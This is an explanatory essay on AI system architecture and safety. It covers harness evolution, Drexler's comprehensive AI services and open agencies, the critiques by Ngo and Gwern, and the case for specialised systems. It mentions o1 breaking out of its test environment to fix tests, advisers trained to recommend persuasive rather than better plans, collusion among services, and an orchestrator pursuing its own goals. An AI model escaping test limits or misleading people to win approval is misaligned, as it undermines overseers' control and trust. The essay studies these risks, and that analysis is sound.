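Some improvements are much easier for a model to absorb through training. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the harness of two small trip-planning agents. On tasks set aside for testing, the 9-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.32 to 0.44. The team then trained that agent on its own best runs, and it scored 0.45 in the original harness. The 4-billion-parameter agent went from 0.16 to 0.30 with the new harness, 0.29 with training alone, and 0.38 with both.

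On a web-browsing test, however, the improvement came from showing the agent two pages of its history instead of one, and it did not carry over into the model. Tian and colleagues conclude that training can teach a model to write differently, but that a change in what the model sees has to stay in the harness. By that reasoning, the insurer might be able to train the model to inspect the sill without a reminder, but would still have to give it this week's repair prices.

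### From system feature to model feature

In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) argue that AI regularly advances through this kind of absorption. In their account, engineers first build an ability into a system of several components, and model developers later train it into one network.

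CSET gives four examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo had one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions, and AlphaGo Zero combined them. Users found that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and OpenAI later trained o1 to reason this way. Cohere trained its Command R models to work with retrieved documents, and a research model called OneGen handles retrieval and writing in a single pass. In safety, the "circuit breakers" method trains a model to interrupt its own harmful output, which developers often use an external filter to block.

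Models also influence system design, because a new model lets engineers build systems that were impossible before. CSET therefore wants governments to support small companies and researchers who build systems, as well as the few laboratories that train frontier models. If CSET is right, a pipeline that later becomes obsolete was not necessarily a waste, since it may have shown developers what to train next. Tian and colleagues also trained their small agents on runs from a harness.

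These examples show that a general model can absorb a separate stage, but not how often this happens, because the report selects cases where it did. Absorbing a stage also does not always remove the external part. Command R still needs a store of documents to search. Anthropic added a separate safety classifier to Fable 5 in 2026, even though it also trains its models to refuse harmful requests.

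### Workarounds and controls

A workaround, such as the hail rule or o1-ioi's subtask prompts, makes up for something the model does badly. A control, such as a payment limit or a run record, benefits someone else by checking, limiting or recording what the model does. Better models should make workarounds unnecessary, but the reasons for a control mostly lie outside the model. Liu makes a similar prediction, and two studies of how harnesses changed over time partly support it.

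Pharos replaced an earlier system, Danus, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. The developers removed a second model that Danus had consulted every hour or two, and they gave each worker problems that took one to two hours instead of about ten minutes. They kept the separate verifier and the shared record of verified results.

Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, read the source code and change history of three harnesses for coding agents. LangChain's deepagents began with many built-in instructions and has since dropped its standard prompt, most of its advice on using tools and its default planning step. A rival called pi began with as little as possible but has added lasting session records and a way to resume after a crash. Dai sums this up as less coaching for the model and more durability.

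Other controls are less certain to last. Of Dai's three harnesses, pi deliberately has no sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can access. None of the three keeps a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai thinks this is because programmers at a terminal don't need such a record. One person analysed only three projects, one of which reuses code from another, but the study suggests that controls persist where users need them, not simply because models cannot replace them.

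Checking stages partly work around a model's weaknesses and partly serve as a control. o3 learned to test its own programs, so a pipeline may no longer need a stage that does only that. An outside check is still useful when somebody must rely on a result without trusting the model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean. That is too long for any human referee to read, so acceptance depended on a program that checks every step. The 2025 olympiad proofs were short enough for human graders, so DeepMind could do without Lean.

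Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which controls to keep. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, parts that blocked actions or forced the agent to stop and check made little difference to the score, while a list of facts found so far and a file of lessons raised it. An operator who kept only what raised the score would remove the blocks. A payment limit, for example, can only lower the number of claims a pipeline completes, but it is useful because it stops the rare bad claim. The insurer should judge it by planting bad claims and counting how many get through.

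Accuracy is the right test for workarounds, and the insurer can run it whenever a new model appears. It would process the same 500 stored claims with and without a stage, then count the claims that only one version gets right. Suppose there are 30 such claims, and the version without the stage is right on 18 of them. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time, so the insurer would need more claims to tell which is better. It might still remove the stage to save maintenance, provided nothing else depends on it.

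Often something else depends on a stage's output. The damage list began as a workaround because the coding model could not read photographs. It is now the auditor's main evidence and the input to the payment check. A new model that reads photographs well could compute the payout without the list, but the insurer would still have to require one.

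## The safety case for many bounded systems over one general system

Some researchers worry that a very capable AI system could pursue its own goals and resist attempts to stop it. They have mostly pictured that system as a single agent that plans and acts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each with a limited task, that together do everything a general agent could. He called this model comprehensive AI services. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to meet new demands.

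### The argument from bounded tasks

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Knowing more history or chemistry would improve its work, but the task would still end with the last sentence of the text. Drexler thinks nearly all practical work, including designing new AI systems, has similar limits of scope, resources and time. This assumes that people can divide large jobs into such tasks without losing much. They can easily divide the handling of a car insurance claim, but not the running of an insurance company for ten years.

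An agent with aims for the distant future has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goals from change, because these help with almost any such aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. A translation system, by contrast, has no use for extra resources next week. Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler infers from this that even a superintelligent system can have a bounded goal.

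The safety case for bounded systems assumes that training produces the bounded goal the developers intended, and that a narrow goal leads to narrow means. The second assumption has already failed in a small way. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, reports that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The task was limited, but o1 went outside the limits its testers had in mind to complete it.

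Drexler also expects optimisation to keep abilities narrow. Just as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers, a model whose developers try to save parameters should lose whatever its task doesn't need. This will happen only if developers try to limit resource use and side effects, and if removing an ability takes fewer resources than keeping it. Developers now make most specialised models by tuning general ones, so removing an ability often takes more. Even OvisOCR3, a small model for reading documents, can still do some mathematical calculation, which transcription hardly requires. A model that can only mark damaged pixels fits Drexler's description better.

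The last step is that a collection of services need not behave like one agent. Some services can propose plans while others look for faults in them. Drexler argues that they will find it hard to collude against their users if there are many of them, with different histories and aims, no memory of earlier rounds and little knowledge of one another. Suppose five critics each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a harmful plan. At least one will notice it in

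1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

of cases. That advantage disappears if all five notice exactly the same things, as it does for judges that share their errors.

If all these steps hold, a self-directed general agent adds little that services can't provide, so companies have only weak reasons to build one. Drexler still saw risks in services. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that interacting services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. People could also give a system an open-ended goal on purpose. In one of his examples, a system with internet access has to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, and it might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

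### Open agencies

By 2023, single language models could translate, write code and answer medical questions, tasks that Drexler had expected to need separate systems. His revised proposal was for "open agencies", in which some models generate alternative plans and others criticise them to help people choose. Agents with fixed budgets and schedules then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while independent monitors check the results. Each model receives its goal as a prompt, so it has no standing goal to defend. People can read the plans because the components pass them to one another.

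Drexler adds that a division of labour doesn't imply a division of competence, and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. This changes the safety argument considerably. Part of the protection in the 2019 version came from components that couldn't do anything beyond their own tasks, whereas in the 2023 version it comes from limits on what each component may see and do, and from the people and programs that check its work.

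People can only choose well between an AI adviser's plans if its advice is honest, and Drexler argues in a 2019 report that this depends on how training rewards the adviser. Suppose it can recommend plan A, which would save an insurer €10 million and has a 40% chance of acceptance, or plan B, which would save €6 million but sounds attractive enough to have a 90% chance. If training rewards actual savings, plan B has the higher expected reward, at 0.9 × 6 = €5.4 million against 0.4 × 10 = €4 million for plan A. The adviser therefore learns to recommend whatever people will accept, and to make it sound good. If training instead scores each plan by what it would save once accepted, plan A scores higher, and making a plan more persuasive doesn't raise its score. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour advisers that please their customers.

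Some systems in use in 2026 resemble open agencies. Allianz's claims system and the mathematics system Pharos separate planning from checking, and Allianz leaves the final decision to a person. The idea has also influenced research funding. In 2024, davidad noted in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that he still considered Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA, an open agency architecture. But many successful agents are built differently. In Malena's 24-hour sessions, one model plans the work, does it and judges whether it has improved.

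### Does the cost of training favour specialists?

Drexler's later argument, in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), is economic. The computation C needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D. Developers get the best results by increasing D in proportion to N, so

C ∝ N · D ∝ N²

A model a tenth the size costs about a hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could pay for 100 models with 50 billion each. Together they would have ten times as many parameters, and each would be far cheaper to run. Drexler expects large models to become coordinators, whose speciality is the general work of understanding a request and delegating its parts.

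The calculation leaves out training data. Each smaller model needs a tenth as much text as the large one, so 100 of them need ten times as much in total, and good text on narrow subjects is scarce. If the models share text instead, much of each model's training goes into learning the same grammar and general knowledge.

Critics of the 2019 report made the related objection in 2023 that it had overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In a hypothetical case, a general model costs $1 billion to train, adapting it to one service costs $1 million, and training a specialist from scratch costs $100 million. An operator that needs only one service should train the specialist. From the eleventh service onwards, adapting the general model is cheaper overall ($1.011 billion against $1.1 billion for eleven services), and each further service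 costs $1 million instead of $100 million.

If specialised services are built on general models, automation will spread suddenly rather than one task at a time. Only a few companies will be able to afford to develop those models, and a flaw in one may reappear in thousands of services, although a small number of developers is easier to supervise. Specialisation survives mainly because a small tuned model is cheaper to run. Drexler wrote in 2025 that he had had no idea how strong and general language models would become, but he maintains that the broader picture still holds.

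Another forecast from 2023 was that the first system to look like general AI might be a manager connected to many existing specialist systems. ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves at the time, but a program that passed the position to the chess engine Stockfish could beat any human. Even a brilliant general model would do better to call Stockfish than to work out the moves itself, just as people use calculators. The arrangement might also be safer, because a chess engine that can output only moves can do little harm. The risk would grow if the manager could redesign its specialists or build new ones.

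These forecasts were right about coordination and less accurate about specialists. Perplexity Computer coordinates many models, but general ones from a few large companies do most of its planning, research and coding. Its dedicated image and video models better fit the forecast of specialists joined together. Small specialised models perform best on ordinary document pages, and general models still call calculators and search programs. In coding, however, OpenAI merged its separate model back into the main one, and in mathematics DeepMind replaced two specialised systems with a version of Gemini. The chemistry model that performed worse than its general counterpart is also evidence against the idea that each subject will have its own expert model.

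*Orchestrating Intelligence* also predicts that models will increasingly exchange lists of numbers instead of text. This would reduce how much information they lose at each handoff, but it conflicts with Drexler's case for open agencies, which relies on plans that people can read.

### Do services stay bounded once somebody combines them?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

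Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it. He accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but he objects to requiring that people can specify, or even understand, what each module does, because learned interfaces tend to work better than designed ones. Many services would also need the same underlying abilities, so merging them would be efficient.

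The 2026 evidence mostly supports Ngo on this point. General models now handle several stages that engineers once built by hand, and the services in current products share abilities because they share models. Dividing the work still helped in some cases, such as when a lead model built web applications with a cheaper worker model. Ngo's objection is also about competitiveness, and an operator may accept a somewhat weaker system to get interfaces it can inspect.

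Ngo's concern about the component that combines the services is harder to answer. That overseer needs broad knowledge, has to plan and monitor long projects, and can use every other service. If it has a goal of its own, it can use those services to pursue that goal, however limited each of them is. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, so the dispute again depends on whether the work can be divided well. In a 2025 essay, Drexler similarly warns that an orchestrating model could direct enormous resources while having minimal capabilities itself. Testing that model in isolation could easily miss the danger.

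Current coordinators differ in how tightly their designers limit them. Fugu Ultra's plans stop at five steps, while Perplexity Computer creates more sub-agents when it runs into a problem. An operator can limit a coordinator with a budget, a deadline and a fixed list of services. Ordinary code can enforce all three. The limits become harder to set as the job gets longer. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the hundreds of intermediate results Pharos established on the way to its proof.

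Ngo also agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do them all, and that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. But he expected people to build unified agents eventually, and thought those agents would overtake the services. He therefore valued the proposal more as a research programme than as a forecast.

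### The competitive pull from tools toward agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains why services might not stay limited even if limited ones are safer. A tool AI only gives information and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent AI acts for itself. Most users want the result more than the advice.

Human review also slows the system down. Suppose a claim takes 100 minutes to settle, 10 of which are human review. Removing the review would make the process only 11% faster. If the models then become nine times as fast, their work takes 10 minutes instead of 90, and removing the review would double the speed. The faster the models become, the more time human review takes relative to the rest of the process, and the more speed is gained by removing it.

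Human review may also contribute less as models improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players weaker than grandmasters left most of the play to the programs but still improved the result by choosing among their suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Users also check less as they come to trust a tool. When the volunteers saw only the next step, they approved more than half of the unsafe requests, which suggests that approval can become a formality even without years of habit.

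Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult a database. A vision model that can request another photograph of the sill should do better than one that has to judge from the five it received. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting helps can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act.

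The proof covers performance, though, not the harm an agent might do while learning or after a mistake. A person can ignore a bad recommendation, but when an agent makes a bad payment, the money has already been sent. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Drexler's 2019 report distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. The need for speed can justify giving AI control of tactical decisions, such as how to steer a car. Strategic decisions allow more time and have higher stakes, people can evaluate the advice they receive, and senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority. Ngo doubts that people will keep control of strategy. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, he argues, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and may give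 the system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

By 2026 the pressure to use general agents was strong in software and research, where agents edit files, run programs and work for hours. Tests and scores make many of their mistakes easy to find. Businesses have been more cautious where errors reach customers. Allianz left the payment decision to a person, and Salesforce moved mandatory steps from its agents to scripts. Both companies could loosen these limits later, so these examples show only that competition hasn't yet removed them.

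### When every component is a general-purpose model

If every component of the insurer's pipeline is a general-purpose model, a component's abilities no longer limit the damage it can do. The model that writes letters could also write a program to attack the payment system. The harness has to prevent this by withholding tools and network access, and a mistake in those permissions is much more dangerous than it would be with a model that could only write letters.

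The components also become more alike, which is one of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier. Even without collusion, a checker built on the same model as the component it checks may miss the same errors. The operator can give the checker different instructions and evidence, or use a model from another developer, as Fugu Ultra did when Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed GPT-5.5's server. Models from different companies may still share weaknesses because they learn from much of the same public text.

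Memory is easier to control. Drexler recommends running each component from a fixed state, with no record of earlier tasks, so that it can't build up a plan over many rounds. An operator can do this with any model by starting each call with a fresh context. But the system then can't learn from last week's claims unless somebody reviews the lessons and adds them to the instructions.

The remaining safety case depends more on the roles models are given than on the models themselves, which weakens the claim that a market of specialised models would be safer in itself. Expert orchestration, for example, would send a legal question to a model with high scores in law. If that model is a tuned version of a general one, its law scores don't measure what else it can do.

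### The case from specification and governance

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialised systems on grounds that don't depend on superintelligence. It calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. By this definition, a service that only settles car claims is specialised even if it runs on an enormous language model.

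They first address a strong statistical argument for generality, Stein's paradox. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the average repair cost in each of k regions, where k is at least three. It can use each region's own average, or adjust all the averages together. If x is the list of regional averages, measured from some fixed reference value, and each has the same error variance σ², the James–Stein estimate is

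x̂ = (1 − (k − 2)σ² / ‖x‖²) · x

With five regions, σ² = 1 and ‖x‖² = 12, this moves every average a quarter of the way towards the reference value. On average, the total squared error is lower than with separate estimates, even if the regions are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. The theorem also guarantees only a lower total error, so the estimate for one unusual region can get worse.

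The safety case for bounded systems begins with security. A standard way to protect privacy adds noise to every parameter during training, so larger models are harder to protect without making them perform worse. With many parameters, honest training examples also lie far apart, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. Longer inputs give attackers more opportunities, and the broad web data behind general models is difficult to clean. These arguments apply to the model inside a system, but generality is defined by what the system offers users. For example, restricting a large model to car insurance claims makes the service specialised but does not reduce the model's number of parameters.

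Security also depends on factors other than a model's size and breadth. In the *Trident* tests, undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood the AgentDojo attacks far better than the older GPT-4.1, though both are broad general models.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also criticise the EU AI Act, which they say restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Act's high-risk duties, such as record-keeping, depend on how a model is used, not on whether it is specialised.

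Their more persuasive argument concerns specifications, which state exactly what a component does and what it can't do safely. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, does one precisely defined job. Cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and engineers use it in almost all complex software. For some programs, a computer can even prove before release that the code meets its specification. Such proofs are rarely possible for learned models, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a good translation or a fair letter. Some specifications would run to millions of lines, and people disagree about others, such as which posts a social network should remove.

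For such tasks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides and how. Societies have never agreed on an exact formula for punishing crimes, but their constitutions set out how to make and change the law. WeBuildAI, a system for distributing donated food, applies this idea to software by giving donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs the scheme a say in who receives each donation. Each participant can write down a model of their preferences or have the software learn one from their choices.

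An insurer could do something similar for damage that its assessors disagree about, by writing down who decides borderline cases, how a driver can appeal and who may change the rules. MYCIN's "czar", who had the final word on the program's medical rules, was a simple version of this. The procedure would work equally well with one general model or four specialised ones.
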